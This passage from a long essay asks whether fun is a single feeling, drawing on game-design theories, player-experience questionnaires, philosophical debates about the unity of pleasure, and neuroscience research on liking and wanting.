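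Part of this dispute is about words, and the label "kfun" settles that part. Both men can agree that people like jokes and steep drops, and that Koster's book is about something narrower. The remaining disagreement is about psychology. Koster thinks physical thrills become fun when a person is learning to master her body's signals, as in riding a bike. He points out that seasickness affects the inner ear in much the same way as other thrills and is no fun. That shows only that stimulating the inner ear isn't enough to produce fun. The woman on the roller coaster chose to be there, trusts the bar across her lap and knows the ride will end in two minutes. None of this may be true of the seasick passenger, and any of these differences could explain why only the coaster is fun, without mastery.

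Other designers and critics were also unconvinced by Koster's theory. Montfort (2005), in *A Theory of Fun Reviewed*, found little real argument in the book. Bartle (2014), in *Fun Reading*, calls it the best book on why people design games as they do, but he doesn't accept that games are all about learning. For large online games he prefers the idea that play is about the self, though he raises the possibility that players are learning who they are. If that counts as learning, it is hard to think of a game that Koster's theory would rule out. If it doesn't, Koster's reply leaves him with a list of his own: kfun, delight, thrills and the social emotions.

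### Asking people when they had fun

Oh and Pham started from people's experiences rather than from games, asking them to describe a recent time when they "really had fun". They interviewed 21 people for 45 minutes to two hours each and collected 145 written accounts. The stories included haunted houses, trampolines, fishing trips with no catch, and a weekend of television and stolen Easter candy. From these stories they drew the two conditions of their theory, engagement in something pleasant and liberation from everyday restrictions, which they say give a "unitary explanation" of fun across many activities.

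The liberation half is more interesting. A woman in her early forties, homeless since she was twelve, told Oh and Pham that she had last had fun at a fair when she was ten. She described pleasant experiences since then, such as talking with local children, but firmly denied that they were fun. Oh and Pham take her case to show that people under severe pressure find it hard to have fun even when they have some pleasure.

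They then tested the theory with ratings. In one study, 188 people described an experience that had interested them and rated it for fun, engagement, liberation and the circumstances. Engagement and liberation together accounted for 67 percent of the variation in fun. Novelty and a feeling of connection with other people seemed to increase fun by raising engagement, while spontaneity and clear limits in time and place seemed to increase it by raising liberation. In a second study, 296 people described a time when they had either had fun or felt happy, and engagement and liberation accounted for about 42 percent of the variation in fun. The figure may be lower partly because most people described very good days, so their fun ratings varied little.

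These figures are less impressive than they look, because each person rated everything in one sitting, just after writing about a single memory, and someone who remembers a day fondly may rate it highly on everything. The theory is also partly circular, because if engagement means immersion in something pleasant, half of the theory amounts to the claim that fun is enjoyable.

The puzzle fits Oh and Pham's theory badly, because a woman who spends most of a train journey stuck on a grid isn't obviously free of anything. Oh and Pham also report that pursuing a goal can spoil fun. One student played Mario Kart for five hours because she wanted to win, and only grew angrier. Parties and amusement parks are the clearest cases of fun for Oh and Pham but doubtful ones for Koster, who would start with the puzzle. These two careful attempts to say what fun is center on different activities, which is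 some evidence that the word covers more than one thing.

### Ten factors in a questionnaire

Game researchers have tried to measure the parts of a player's experience separately. The Player Experience Inventory has three questions about each of ten qualities. Five concern the playing itself: ease of control, challenge, feedback on progress, clear goals and rules, and the look and sound of the game. The other five concern what the player gets out of it: meaning, mastery, immersion, autonomy and curiosity. Vanden Abeele, Spiel and colleagues built the inventory with 64 experts and data from 529 players, as they describe in *Development and validation of the player experience inventory*.

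They checked the ten qualities with factor analysis, a statistical method that uses hidden quantities, called factors, to explain why some answers rise and fall together. Ten factors fitted the answers well. All the factors were positively correlated, but some much more strongly than others. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, the correlation was only 0.14 between autonomy and clear goals, but 0.65 between meaning and immersion. Herrlich, Krekhov and Spiel also found support for ten factors when they tested a German version on 506 people.

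The largest test included a direct check for one general factor behind the ten. Perrig (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding User Experience*, reports on 1,518 players in Britain who each rated a game they had played recently or knew well. On a common index of fit, where 1 is perfect and anything above 0.95 counts as excellent, ten separate factors scored 0.956, and adding a general factor above them lowered the score to 0.897. Yet the usual measure of consistency for all thirty questions together was 0.91 out of 1, so a researcher who calculated only that figure might have concluded that the questions measure one thing.

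Perrig advises against adding the ten scores into a total, partly because a game may be hard to control by design, in which case a low score for control isn't a fault. *Harness-of-Harness* (2026), a study of AI systems that develop software over several days, follows this advice in its playtest of a game.

None of this shows that there are ten kinds of fun. Clear rules, for example, help people have fun but are not a kind of fun. The number also depended on the researchers' choices. Vanden Abeele and colleagues set their software to extract ten factors and cut the questionnaire from 52 questions to 30, dropping some because they were related to more than one factor. That is a sensible way to build a questionnaire, but it makes separate factors more likely to appear. They also left out social interaction and story, because many games have neither, so the inventory could not measure the fellowship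 that made the dinner fun. Another questionnaire, designed around three psychological needs, gave a different count. When Kayser, Perrig and Brühlmann (2021) tested it on 369 players, six or seven factors described the answers better than three.

The inventory has a separate set of three questions about enjoyment, whose answers do form a single factor. In Perrig's data, that factor's correlations with the ten qualities ranged from 0.37 for progress feedback to 0.78 for immersion. But the three questions ask whether the player liked the game, found it entertaining and had a good time, which is close to asking the same thing three times. The answers would agree even if "a good time" meant something different with each game, so they don't show that the ten qualities all contribute to one kind of enjoyment.

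Consistent answers are also little evidence that fun is a single signal. Haider, Wallner and colleagues (2024), in *An Investigation of the Test-Retest Reliability of the miniPXI*, found that a single question about overall enjoyment gave reliable answers when they asked it again. But a consistent rating can still combine different pleasures, as when a diner gives a restaurant four stars on two occasions for both its soup and its service.

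### The same ratings from one enjoyment or several

Suppose the woman scores the puzzle 8 for challenge and 0 for fellowship, and the joking 0 for challenge and 8 for fellowship. If each point of challenge or fellowship produces one unit of the same enjoyment, she gets 8 units of it from each activity. If challenge and fellowship produce different sorts of enjoyment, she gets 8 units of one sort from the puzzle and 8 of the other from the joking. Her scores are the same in both cases, so even a good list of sources can't show that the enjoyments differ in kind. Whether they would feel different to her is a separate question.

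The opposite mistake is to infer a common cause from correlated ratings. In this invented example, the pleasure each of four people gets from a puzzle is separate from the pleasure they get from a roller coaster. Ana and Dan score generously and add a point to every rating, while Ben and Cleo score strictly and subtract one.

| Person | Pleasure in the puzzle | Pleasure in the coaster | Scoring habit | Puzzle rating | Coaster rating |
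|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 6 | +1 | 7 | 7 |
| Ben | 6 | 4 | −1 | 5 | 3 |
| Cleo | 4 | 6 | −1 | 3 | 5 |
| Dan | 4 | 4 | +1 | 5 | 5 |

The two pleasures are unrelated, since one of the two people who love the puzzle also loves the coaster, and so does one of the two who don't love the puzzle. But the ratings have a correlation of 0.5, and a factor analysis of many such ratings would find a common factor that reflects only scoring habits.

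The same eight ratings also fit the opposite explanation, that fun is a single enjoyment. The "scoring habit" column would then be each person's general capacity for fun, and the differences in the two pleasure columns would be mistakes in filling in the form. A single enjoyment would explain the whole correlation, so the ratings give no reason to prefer either explanation.

Each player in Perrig's study rated only one game, so the correlations mix differences between people with differences between games. A well-funded studio can pay for both clear instructions and good graphics, and those two scores would then rise together regardless of what happened in the players' minds.

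Researchers could separate the explanations by having the same people rate many activities on many days, along with something unrelated to fun, such as the loudness of a tone. People who tend to give high scores should rate the tones high too, and the researchers could then correct for that tendency. If a person's enjoyment of puzzles and roller coasters still rose and fell together from day to day, a shared process would become more plausible, though changes in mood could produce the same pattern.

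A stronger test would raise enjoyment in two ways. Suppose a friend's company raises the woman's rating of a puzzle from 5 to 7, and cleverer clues do the same. If enjoyment is a single quantity, anything that depends only on enjoyment, perhaps including how soon she wants another puzzle, should change equally in both cases. A consistent difference would suggest that the two ratings of 7 reflect different things. The researchers would have to check that the friend wasn't just adding a reason to play again, such as the chance to see each other.

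In *On the dynamics of affective states during play and the role of confusion*, Volden, Jarma Montoya and colleagues (2025) had 40 people play a deliberately confusing game and report their state every minute. Players who reported more confusion felt less mastery afterwards, but the researchers found no clear relation between confusion and immersion. If both scores reflected only how good the experience was overall, confusion should have lowered both. But a technical fault lost eight players' final answers, and a study this small could easily miss a real effect on immersion. Even a clear result would not rule out the possibility that mastery and immersion are two sources of a single enjoyment.

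Boredom might be more informative. After three hours of puzzles, the woman will probably be sick of them. If her friends' jokes also stop amusing her, even though she is rested and fed, that would suggest the puzzles wore out something she also needs to enjoy jokes. If she finds the jokes as funny as ever, the two enjoyments may be separate, or she may have run out of interesting puzzles without any change in her capacity for enjoyment.

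## What all pleasures might have in common

Suppose the woman gets sick of puzzles but still enjoys her friends' jokes. The two enjoyments would then wear out separately, though they could feel alike while they lasted. Philosophers have argued for more than a century about whether pleasures feel alike, but usually about pleasure in general rather than fun. If all pleasures share a feeling, then all fun shares it, because fun is a kind of pleasure. The reverse doesn't follow, because a hot bath and a finished proof might have no feeling in common even if a puzzle, a joke and a steep drop did.

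### The heterogeneity problem

People naturally expect pleasures to have something in common. Moen (2012), in *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, points out that children don't need rules to tell which experiences are pleasures, and that people easily say one thing is more pleasant than another. In his example of eating bread, the first four slices are pleasant, the fifth and sixth are neutral, and anyone who eats past the seventh starts to suffer, as if the experience were moving down a single scale.

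But many people who look for the common element can't find it. This is the heterogeneity problem, and it amounts to a short argument:

1. If all pleasures shared a feeling, people would find it by introspection, that is, by examining their own experience.
2. People who examine their pleasures find no such feeling.
3. So pleasures share no feeling.

Moen quotes the best-known versions. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian moral philosopher, considered pleasures ranging from coarse bodily enjoyments to refined intellectual ones. The only common quality he could find was a relation to desire, which he expressed with the word "desirable". Derek Parfit denied that there is any distinctive quality common to pleasures such as quenching a great thirst, enjoying music, reading a tragedy, cracking an intellectual problem and knowing that one's child is happy. Fred Feldman contrasted the warm, drowsy pleasure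 of lying on a quiet beach with the cool, wet pleasure of drinking a beer on a hot day.

Parfit's list is weaker evidence than it looks, because it may mix different things that are all called pleasure. In *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire*, Heathwood (2006) distinguishes pleasant sensations, enjoyment, and being pleased that something is so. He reports being pleased that the Red Sox won the World Series while feeling no pleasant sensation. Knowing that one's child is happy may also be a case of being pleased without a pleasant sensation. The puzzle, the joke and the roller coaster may have more in common than the items on Parfit's list, because all three are cases of enjoyment, which on Heathwood's account requires experiencing the thing at the time. Feldman's example is harder to dismiss, because sunbathing and drinking beer both involve pleasant sensations but feel very different.

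### Feelings that are easy to miss

The first premise assumes that people are good at noticing what is in their own experience. Bramble (2013), in *The distinctive feeling theory of pleasure*, denies this. He thinks an experience is pleasant if it contains one particular feeling, which he calls "the pleasant feeling". Pleasures can still feel different from one another, because this feeling is only one ingredient among others. It usually comes in tiny, almost imperceptible amounts scattered through the experience. The sunbather and the beer drinker both have plenty of it, in different patterns. Bramble suggests thinking of an orgasm to get an idea of the feeling in a large dose.

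He takes his evidence about introspection from two other philosophers. Daniel Haybron describes living with a whining refrigerator. After a while the owner stops hearing it, and he doesn't notice his headache or how unpleasant the noise had been until the compressor cuts out and the room goes silent. Eric Schwitzgebel describes his wife telling him that he seems angry about having to do the dishes again. He looks for the anger and sincerely concludes that he isn't angry, but he is mistaken.

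The refrigerator example is only loosely parallel, because the owner missed a background noise, whereas a woman who examines her pleasure during a roller coaster's first drop is attending to something strong. The dishes example is closer, because Schwitzgebel was looking for the very feeling he missed. But he knew from other occasions what anger felt like. Someone looking for the pleasant feeling that all pleasures might share has only ever felt it mixed with something else, if she has felt it at all.

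Broi (2023), in *From the Heterogeneity Problem to a Natural-Kind Approach to Pleasure*, asks why feelings too faint to notice individually should add up to a noticeable pleasure yet remain impossible to pick out. Bramble has no independent evidence that they do. His theory explains why introspection wouldn't reveal the shared feeling, but for the same reason introspection can provide little support for the theory. If Bramble is right, fun is one feeling, though it could still have many sources and several brain processes could produce it.

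In a conference talk, Cheong (2026) argues that the heterogeneity problem depends mostly on what he calls the isolatability requirement, the assumption that if a felt quality makes experiences pleasant, people must be able to isolate it. An itch meets this requirement because a person can attend to the itch and ignore the sweater that causes it. Cheong rejects the requirement because it treats pleasantness too much like a sensation.

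Broi gives two examples of experiences whose parts people can't isolate. The flavor of a strawberry combines taste and smell, but nobody can separate the two just by paying attention. An untrained listener who hears a chord may be unable to pick out its notes, though a musician can do so easily. These cases make the first premise doubtful, because the notes are in the listener's experience even though she can't pick them out.

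But there is other evidence that flavors and chords have parts. People who gradually lose their sense of smell tend to complain first that they can't taste flavors, and musicians can name the notes in a chord. The nearest equivalent for pleasure is a joke that goes stale. The listener still gets the point, but the pleasantness has gone. She can tell that something is missing, but it is much harder to tell whether the same thing is missing from a puzzle she has grown tired of. Dropping the requirement that a shared feeling be isolatable therefore removes an objection to it but gives little reason to believe it exists.

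### Pleasantness and loudness

Other philosophers deny the second premise and say that introspection does find something that all pleasures share. Aaron Smuts gives the simplest answer, which is that they all feel good, and he doubts that anyone can analyze this further. He adds that people compare pleasures largely from memory, which keeps too little detail for a careful comparison. Moen objects that Smuts is just telling people to look, which won't persuade those who have looked and found nothing. Smuts could still be right, since explanations have to stop somewhere. His view supports the claim that fun is one feeling, but he says little about what that feeling is like.

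Shelly Kagan compares pleasantness to loudness. A symphony, falling rain and a chirping bird sound quite different, but people can rank them by loudness. Loudness is a dimension along which sounds vary, not a kind of sound or a part of one that someone could hear on its own. Kagan suggests that pleasantness is a dimension of experiences in the same way. This would explain why so many people have looked for an extra ingredient that all pleasures share and failed to find it.

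Roger Crisp prefers to compare pleasantness with color rather than loudness. Red doesn't resemble blue, yet both are colors, and pleasures may differ in a similar way while all being enjoyable. If pleasantness is like loudness, people can rank all pleasures by how pleasant they are, just as they can say that rain is louder than a bird. If it is like color, pleasures still have something in common, but no ranking follows, because red isn't more colored than blue.

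Moen develops the loudness version and treats pleasure and pain as opposite sides of a single dimension. This helps with an objection from Heathwood, who asks how one feeling could be the opposite of another. Middle C on a piano, for example, isn't the opposite of F sharp on a banjo. On Moen's view, pleasure and pain are opposites in the way that hot and cold are.

Moen also thinks his view describes experience better than a theory he finds in Jeremy Bentham, in which an inner meter registers the pleasure of every experience separately from the experience itself. Someone who jams her finger feels the pain in the finger, rather than a neutral sensation there and a general drop in pleasure. Someone who pinches her finger while eating chocolate can feel a mild pain and a mild pleasure at once, which is odd if she has only one meter. Both cases make sense if each experience has its own degree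 of pleasantness.

Bramble objects that loudness and pleasantness behave differently at zero. Turning the volume of a tune down to zero removes the tune, but a man who gets bored in the park still has the experience of sitting there. Temperature is a better comparison, because a bath can be warm, cold or neither and still be a bath.

The bigger problem is that these analogies only show how unlike experiences could share a dimension. This is easy to check for sounds, since the same radio knob turns down both rain and birdsong. The dispute is over whether anything similar is true of the pleasantness of puzzles and roller coasters. Moen defends his view mostly by arguing that it avoids its rivals' problems. He also offers an argument from evolution, which he calls speculative. He argues that consciousness could help an animal survive only by guiding its actions, so experiences must have had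 a good or bad tone from the start. But even if that is right, food and safety could have had different good tones.

If Moen and Kagan are right, fun is one feeling in the sense that people can rank all instances of it by how pleasant they are. People may still choose a less pleasant activity, for example because they promised friends they would do it.

Introspection is unlikely to decide between these views. Moen reports that the taste of ice cream, being loved and reading a detective story seem to share "a certain kind of positive buzz". Heathwood finds no such shared feeling. Labukt (2012), in *Hedonic Tone and the Heterogeneity of Pleasure*, sees no clear evidence from introspection or science that pleasures lack a common quality. According to Broi, he also admits that his own attempts to find one were inconclusive. This disagreement among careful people about the same kind of experience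 leaves both the second premise and its denial with little support.

### Wanting what one already has

Attitude theorists accept the heterogeneity argument but think that all pleasures, however different they feel, are united by how people respond to them. In Heathwood's version, a sensation is pleasant if the person, while having it, wants to be having it for its own sake. By "wanting" he means only being in favor of something, or giving it a mental "thumbs up", so a person can want something she already has.

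Someone who cleans a cut with rubbing alcohol may want to feel the sting because it shows that the alcohol is working. Under this definition the sting isn't a pleasure, because he doesn't want it for its own sake. The words "at that moment" can also exclude the experience of the man playing on his phone at two in the morning. He wants the next round, but he may not be at all in favor of the experience he is having now.

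Heathwood's paper covers only pleasant sensations, though he hopes to give a similar account of enjoyment, which would include fun. Feldman bases his theory on a different attitude, being pleased by something, which he doesn't reduce to desire. On either theory, the woman's puzzle, jokes and roller coaster are pleasures for the same reason. She is in favor of each, or pleased by it, while it is happening.

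Of the theories so far, this theory fits best with the claim that a single scale can represent people's choices. Heathwood argues that it makes pleasures and pains comparable, because wanting something and wanting to avoid it are comparable. But his definition counts only the desires a person has for an experience's own sake while she is having it, whereas her choices come beforehand and reflect all of her reasons, including promises. He also assumes that the strengths of desires for very different things fall on a common scale, and someone who doubts that pleasures are comparable may well doubt this too.

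The attitude theory also explains why everybody wants pleasure, because on this theory an experience that nobody wants isn't a pleasure. The philosopher J. N. Findlay pointed out that if pleasure were just a quality of experience, like sweetness, it would be an accident that everybody wants it. Bramble, who discusses this as an objection to his own view, replies that people want pleasure because they recognize that it is good. As evidence, he says that people in an existential crisis, who think nothing is worth anything, stop pursuing pleasures they can still feel. But they may also be feeling less pleasure, so the example doesn't clearly support him.

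The most common objection to attitude theories is that they get the explanation backwards. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love pious things because they are pious, or whether those things are pious because the gods love them. Moen asks a similar question about pancakes. Most people would say they want pancakes because pancakes taste pleasant. But if "pleasant" means "wanted", they are only saying that they want pancakes because they want them.

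Attitude theorists can answer part of this. On their view, the taste of pancakes is pleasant because the person eating them wants it as she eats. She can want pancakes beforehand because she expects to have that later desire, which isn't circular. It is harder to explain why she wants the taste while she is eating. She might say that it is sweet, but if asked why she wants sweetness, she can only say that she does. Heathwood accepts that reasons end somewhere. In his example, he wants to walk into a pub to order a beer, to order it so that he can drink it, and to drink it so that he can taste it, but he has no further reason for wanting to taste it.

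Smuts also can't give a reason why a taste feels good. But theories based on feeling are stronger on this point, because "it feels good" sounds like a reason to want more of something in a way that "I want it" doesn't.

*An Honest Look at Hybrid Theories of Pleasure* tries to combine the two approaches. It proposes that pleasures are experiences that, because of how they feel, dispose people to want them. On this view, the taste of chocolate explains the desire for it, as common sense suggests, and pleasures don't all have to feel alike. The theory leaves unexplained why feelings that have nothing in common should all have the same effect on desire. If a single brain process turned out to be responsible, the theory would fit well with the claim that fun is one signal, but it doesn't require such a process.

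Bramble's other objection uses the refrigerator example again. The owner can't dislike a noise he is unaware of, so an attitude theory seems to imply that the noise wasn't unpleasant until it stopped. Broi describes two replies. Heathwood thinks the owner was weakly aware of the noise, and that this is enough for him to dislike it. Feldman denies that a person can have pleasant or unpleasant experiences without being aware of them. Bramble rejects both replies in *Unknown pleasures* (2019). Broi makes the more basic point that nobody has shown why a person must notice something to have an attitude toward it. For example, the owner might have been bracing himself against the noise all morning without noticing it.

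### Twin Amy's day at the amusement park

Pallies and Dietz (2023), in *The Dilemma for Attitude Theories of Pleasure*, ask whether the attitude that makes an experience pleasant always comes with certain feelings that occur only with that attitude. They argue that either answer causes trouble for every version of the attitude theory.

Suppose an attitude theorist says that pleasure and displeasure consist in dispositions to continue or stop an experience, and that these dispositions don't change how the experience feels. Amy spends a wonderful day at an amusement park, riding roller coasters, eating delicious food and joking with her friends. Twin Amy spends an identical day, and everything feels exactly the same to her. The only difference is that Amy is disposed to keep doing these things and Twin Amy is disposed to stop. On this theory, Twin Amy's day is miserable, even though it feels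 just like Amy's. Philosophers call this hedonic inversion.

The reverse case is even stranger. Bob has painful hemorrhoids, loses his job, walks home in freezing rain, breaks his toe, gets dumped by his girlfriend and cries himself to sleep. Twin Bob's day feels exactly the same to him, down to the self-belittling thoughts, but he has the opposite attitudes. According to the theory, Twin Bob might be having an extremely pleasant day. Pallies and Dietz say they don't know what it would mean for this to be true.

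Now suppose the attitude theorist answers that people always have a feeling of attraction when they want an experience in the relevant way. Twin Amy would then lack a feeling that Amy has, so inversion couldn't happen. But all pleasures would share a feeling, which attitude theorists said they had ruled out by introspection. They could reply that attraction comes with different feelings on different occasions, such as enthusiasm and yearning. Bramble's side could then equally say that pleasure is sometimes a feeling of satisfaction and sometimes one of excitement.

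Attitude theorists would gain little by compromising and saying that the feeling of attraction is enough to make an experience pleasant but isn't necessary. Pallies and Dietz describe Amy's friend Cara, who has a wonderful day without that feeling. Cara's twin can have an identical experience and a miserable day, so the same problem arises.

Some attitude theorists accept that inversion is possible. They point out, for example, that people who love beer and people who hate it seem to get the same flavor from it. Pallies and Dietz reply that the total experience still differs, because people who hate beer probably also feel disgust.

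The inversion cases are powerful but hard to imagine. In real people, wanting something to stop changes what they notice and think about. It is difficult to picture Bob's night in detail without picturing him wanting it to end, and that may be part of why a pleasant version seems absurd. Pallies and Dietz show that someone who prefers an attitude theory because pleasures feel so different must also accept the possibility of inversion, though they don't claim to have refuted attitude theories.

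An attitude theorist can hold that fun is one feeling if the attitude always comes with a feeling of attraction, but the theory doesn't support that claim if the attitude needn't come with any particular feeling. Eden Lin argues in *Attitudinal and Phenomenological Theories of Pleasure* (2020) that the two kinds of theory are compatible. Pallies and Dietz read him as accepting a feeling of attraction, which they find at least as elusive as the feeling of pleasure.

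### Several kinds of pleasantness

Pleasures could also lack a common feeling and still each be pleasant because of how they feel. Labukt argues that if there isn't one pleasant feeling, the obvious conclusion is that there are several. Many actual pleasures probably mix more than one of them, which would help to explain why they are so hard to tell apart. In his view, these feelings belong together because they are good in themselves. This is a fifth kind of unity, separate from unity of source, feeling, signal or scale. But if being good is part of what makes an experience a pleasure, it is harder to say that the experience is good because it is pleasant.

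In *On pleasures*, Massin also defines pleasure by its value, as a mental episode that is good for its own sake for the person who has it. He lists fun among dozens of pleasant states, along with joy, relief and thrill. He warns that finding several qualities of pleasantness wouldn't show that pleasures have nothing in common, because the qualities might all be forms of one property. Crisp makes a similar point with his comparison to color.

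Alwood, a philosopher who writes about well-being, has worked out what hedonists should say if pleasures differ in kind. Hedonists usually want all pleasures to share one kind of pleasantness so that they can compare lives by the amount of it. Alwood's pluralist hedonism lets pleasures feel completely different and counts each kind of pleasantness as making life better. Each kind comes in amounts, but pleasure in general has no intensity, so there is no single scale for all of them. His best example is that a person who becomes more joyful has a more intense experience, but one who becomes more tranquil doesn't, at least in the ordinary sense of "intense".

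Suppose an evening of jokes gives the woman 6 units of joy and 2 of tranquility, while a quiet evening by a lake gives her 3 of joy and 5 of tranquility. Both add up to 8, but adding them assumes that a unit of joy equals a unit of tranquility. If tranquility counts double, the lake has the higher total, 13 to 10. If joy counts double, the jokes do, 14 to 11. On Alwood's view, no common intensity determines which weighting is right. Some comparisons are still possible, since an evening with 6 units of joy and 5 of tranquility has at least as much of each as either of the other two.

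This is a problem for psychologists who measure happiness by asking people how good they feel from moment to moment. Daniel Kahneman, who proposed such a measure, assumed that a single value could adequately sum up each moment, but granted that this was an oversimplification. Alwood thinks no single value could sum up a moment adequately. When people report their overall level of pleasure, they may be reporting whichever kind is most noticeable at the time.

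Joy and tranquility are a convincing example of variety in pleasure, but a weaker example of variety in fun. Hardly anyone calls tranquility fun, as the example of the friends sipping wine beside the lake showed. To extend the argument to fun, Alwood would need two kinds of pleasantness within it, perhaps the absorption of a puzzle and the exhilaration of a steep drop, but those may not be as different as joy and tranquility. Even if they are, the woman could choose consistently between puzzles and roller coasters. Under pluralist hedonism, pleasures don't all share one feeling, and no single number measures how pleasant they are. Fun might still be one feeling, and one scale might still represent her choices.

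### Looking for a natural kind

Broi thinks this debate is nearly exhausted because philosophers keep trying to settle it by introspection, which can't be done. People can usually tell whether an experience is pleasant, and often which of two is more pleasant, but the theories disagree about how pleasantness fits into an experience. If pleasantness is a distinct feeling, for example, it might be able to occur by itself, whereas a dimension of experience couldn't, just as loudness can't occur without a sound. People can't settle this by examining the experiences they actually have, because the question is about which experiences are possible.

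He proposes asking whether pleasure is a natural kind, meaning a category that exists in the world whether or not people find it useful. Gold is the standard example. All gold has the same atomic structure, so a chemist who discovers something about one sample can expect it to hold for others. Jade is not a natural kind, because what people had long called jade turned out to be two different minerals.

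The search would start from features that tend to occur together. Pleasures are conscious and feel like something, people are motivated to seek and prolong them, people judge them favorably and remember them when deciding what to do next, and they seem to be good. Most theories define the essence of pleasure by one of these features and then have trouble explaining the rest. Bramble, for instance, has to explain why people want pleasure, and Heathwood why it feels like anything. Broi's approach doesn't require any single feature to be essential. Some mechanism might produce all of them, as the structure of water explains why it is both transparent and drinkable.

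Finding the mechanism would require evidence from evolution, behavior and the brain, and more careful ways of collecting people's reports of their experience. Peter Carruthers has already treated valence, which covers both pleasure and displeasure, as a natural kind. Broi is also open to the possibility that pleasure is like jade. In that case, he suggests, philosophers might have to stop talking about pleasure as such and look for narrower categories that are unified, and hedonism would be in serious difficulty.

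Researchers would still depend on introspection to decide which episodes to study, but only to judge whether an experience is pleasant, which Broi thinks people can do. More importantly, a shared mechanism wouldn't show that pleasures feel alike. It would mainly support the claim that there is one signal, and only if the mechanism carried a single quantity rather than just involving the same parts of the brain in different ways.

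Fun could also fail the test even if pleasure passed it. Dogs, goldfish and parrots are all animals, but they are pets because of how people live with them, not because of any biological mechanism. Similarly, whether an activity is fun depends partly on whether the person is doing it for its own sake. The woman's pleasure in the puzzle might be of the same natural kind as her pleasure in a hot bath, with nothing in the pleasure itself to show that the puzzle is fun.

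## Pleasure in the brain: shared and separate processes

In the 1950s, James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would work to stimulate certain sites in their brains through an electrode, sometimes ignoring food when they were hungry. Olds soon called these sites "pleasure centers". If he was right, he had found the sort of mechanism that Broi wants philosophers to look for. But in his last publication, Olds wrote that it was still an open question whether rewards had any common denominator. Berridge and Kringelbach (2015), in *Pleasure systems in the brain*, doubt that most of the electrodes produced pleasure at all. They think the current mainly made the animals want things.

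### Liking, wanting and learning

Berridge and Kringelbach divide reward into three processes. Liking is the reaction to something pleasant when it arrives, wanting is the motivation to get it, and learning is how associations and expectations about it form. The three usually occur together. A woman who smells coffee wants a cup, likes the first sip and learns which café to go back to.

They also distinguish a liking reaction, which an observer can measure, from the feeling of pleasure. On their first day of life, babies relax their faces and lick their lips when they taste something sweet, and grimace when they taste something bitter. Rats stick out their tongues rhythmically for sugar, and gape and shake their heads for bitter tastes. These reactions change with hunger and with what the animal has learned about a food, so they aren't simple reflexes. They don't prove that a feeling is present,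 since people can show liking reactions to images that flash by too quickly for them to feel anything. But researchers can use them to measure something other than how much an animal eats.

By counting these reactions, researchers have found small "hedonic hotspots" in the rat brain. One is in the nucleus accumbens, a structure deep in the front half of the brain. It measures about one cubic millimeter, a tenth of the whole structure. An opioid drug injected there at least doubles a rat's liking reactions to sugar. In a "coldspot" further back, the same drug halves them, yet the rat still eats more than usual. Other manipulations also change wanting and liking separately:

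| What the researchers did to rats | Wanting | Liking reactions to sweetness |
|---|---|---|
| Opioid drug in the accumbens hotspot | More eating | At least doubled |
| Opioid drug in the accumbens coldspot | More eating | Halved |
| Dopamine stimulation in the hotspot | More eating | No change |
| Drugs that block dopamine | Less seeking of food | No change |
| Electrode in the lateral hypothalamus | At least four times as much eating | No increase, and some signs of disgust |

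Some pleasures don't seem to depend on dopamine, although it is the brain chemical that popular writing most often links to pleasure. Rats that had lost about 99 percent of their dopamine in the relevant pathways reacted normally to sugar. People with Parkinson's disease, who also lose much of their dopamine, rate sweet tastes as highly as other people do. Some patients who take high doses of dopamine-like drugs start to gamble, shop or pursue a hobby compulsively, but they typically don't report intense pleasure. Someone playing on his phone at two in the morning may be in a milder version of the same state.

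Cocaine is a difficult case for the theory because it raises dopamine and people enjoy it. Berridge and Kringelbach suggest that it may also release the brain's own opioids, or that users may mistake strong wanting for pleasure. The second explanation is risky because it discounts people's reports of pleasure exactly when they conflict with the theory. The theory's claim about opioids is also less well supported in humans than in rats. In *A mesocorticolimbic signature of pleasure in the human brain*, Kragel, Treadway and colleagues (2023) note that opioid-blocking drugs have had inconsistent effects on people's pleasure, and that some evidence suggests they affect motivation more.

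Still, the rat experiments are hard to explain if reward is a single process. "The reward signal" could mean at least three things in the brain: a liking reaction, a motivation to get something, or a signal that drives learning. Many neuroscientists think dopamine carries the learning signal as a prediction error, though Berridge and Kringelbach have doubts. The three processes loosely resemble the reward, value and error of a reinforcement learner. But hunger can make a rat want food more before it has learned anything new, whereas the simple learner described earlier changes its values only through experience.

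Of the three components of reward (liking, wanting and learning), liking is the closest to fun, but almost all the evidence about what causes it comes from rats tasting sugar. The ventral pallidum, which receives signals from the nucleus accumbens, also has a hotspot for liking, and damage there makes rats react to sugar with disgust. This doesn't show whether such damage would also reduce a person's enjoyment of a puzzle.

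### Many pleasures, the same places

Evidence about other pleasures comes mostly from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in the blood. Berridge and Kringelbach report that food, sex, drugs, friends, music and art produce strikingly similar activity in areas including the accumbens and the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes. Activity in one part of the orbitofrontal cortex tracks pleasantness particularly well. When people eat a lot of one food, its taste becomes less pleasant and causes less activity there. The food itself hasn't changed, so the activity can't just reflect sweetness.

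The cortical activity seen in scans may be a consequence of pleasure and not part of what produces it. Surgeons in the 1950s removed or disconnected most of the prefrontal lobe in thousands of patients, who seem to have kept most of their pleasures. A six-year-old boy born with almost no cortex "giggled when played with". His doctors thought his responses to people were much stronger than his responses to favorite toys and music, and different in kind. An observer can't tell what he felt, but his case shows that playful behavior doesn't need most of the areas that are active in scans.

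Overlap is also weak evidence of what an area is doing. At many sites in the rat accumbens, a drug that makes the animal eat in a quiet, dark, familiar room makes it fearful in a bright room with loud rock music. If the same site can contribute to desire or dread depending on the room, two pleasures could involve the same areas and still depend on different processes.

### A signature of pleasure

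Kragel and colleagues looked for a shared pattern of activity instead of shared areas. They combined data from 28 fMRI studies, with 494 participants in total. Ten of the studies, with 224 people, involved something pleasant, with two studies each on music, pictures of food, erotic images, money and social contact. The other 18 involved pain, negative emotion or demanding mental tasks. The researchers then used a statistical method to assign weights to about 35,000 points in the brain, so that the weighted pattern would match scans from the pleasant studies and not the others. They call this pattern a signature of pleasure.

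They tested it on four further studies:

| Comparison | People | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant drink or neutral drink | 13 | 0.80 |
| Humorous captions or descriptive captions | 24 | 0.82 |
| Chance of winning $5 or $1 | 26 | 0.68 |
| Winning or losing money | 26 | 0.68 |

The score is the probability that a randomly chosen scan from the first condition matches the signature better than a randomly chosen scan from the second, so 0.5 is chance. The result for drinks narrowly missed statistical significance, which is unsurprising with only 13 people.

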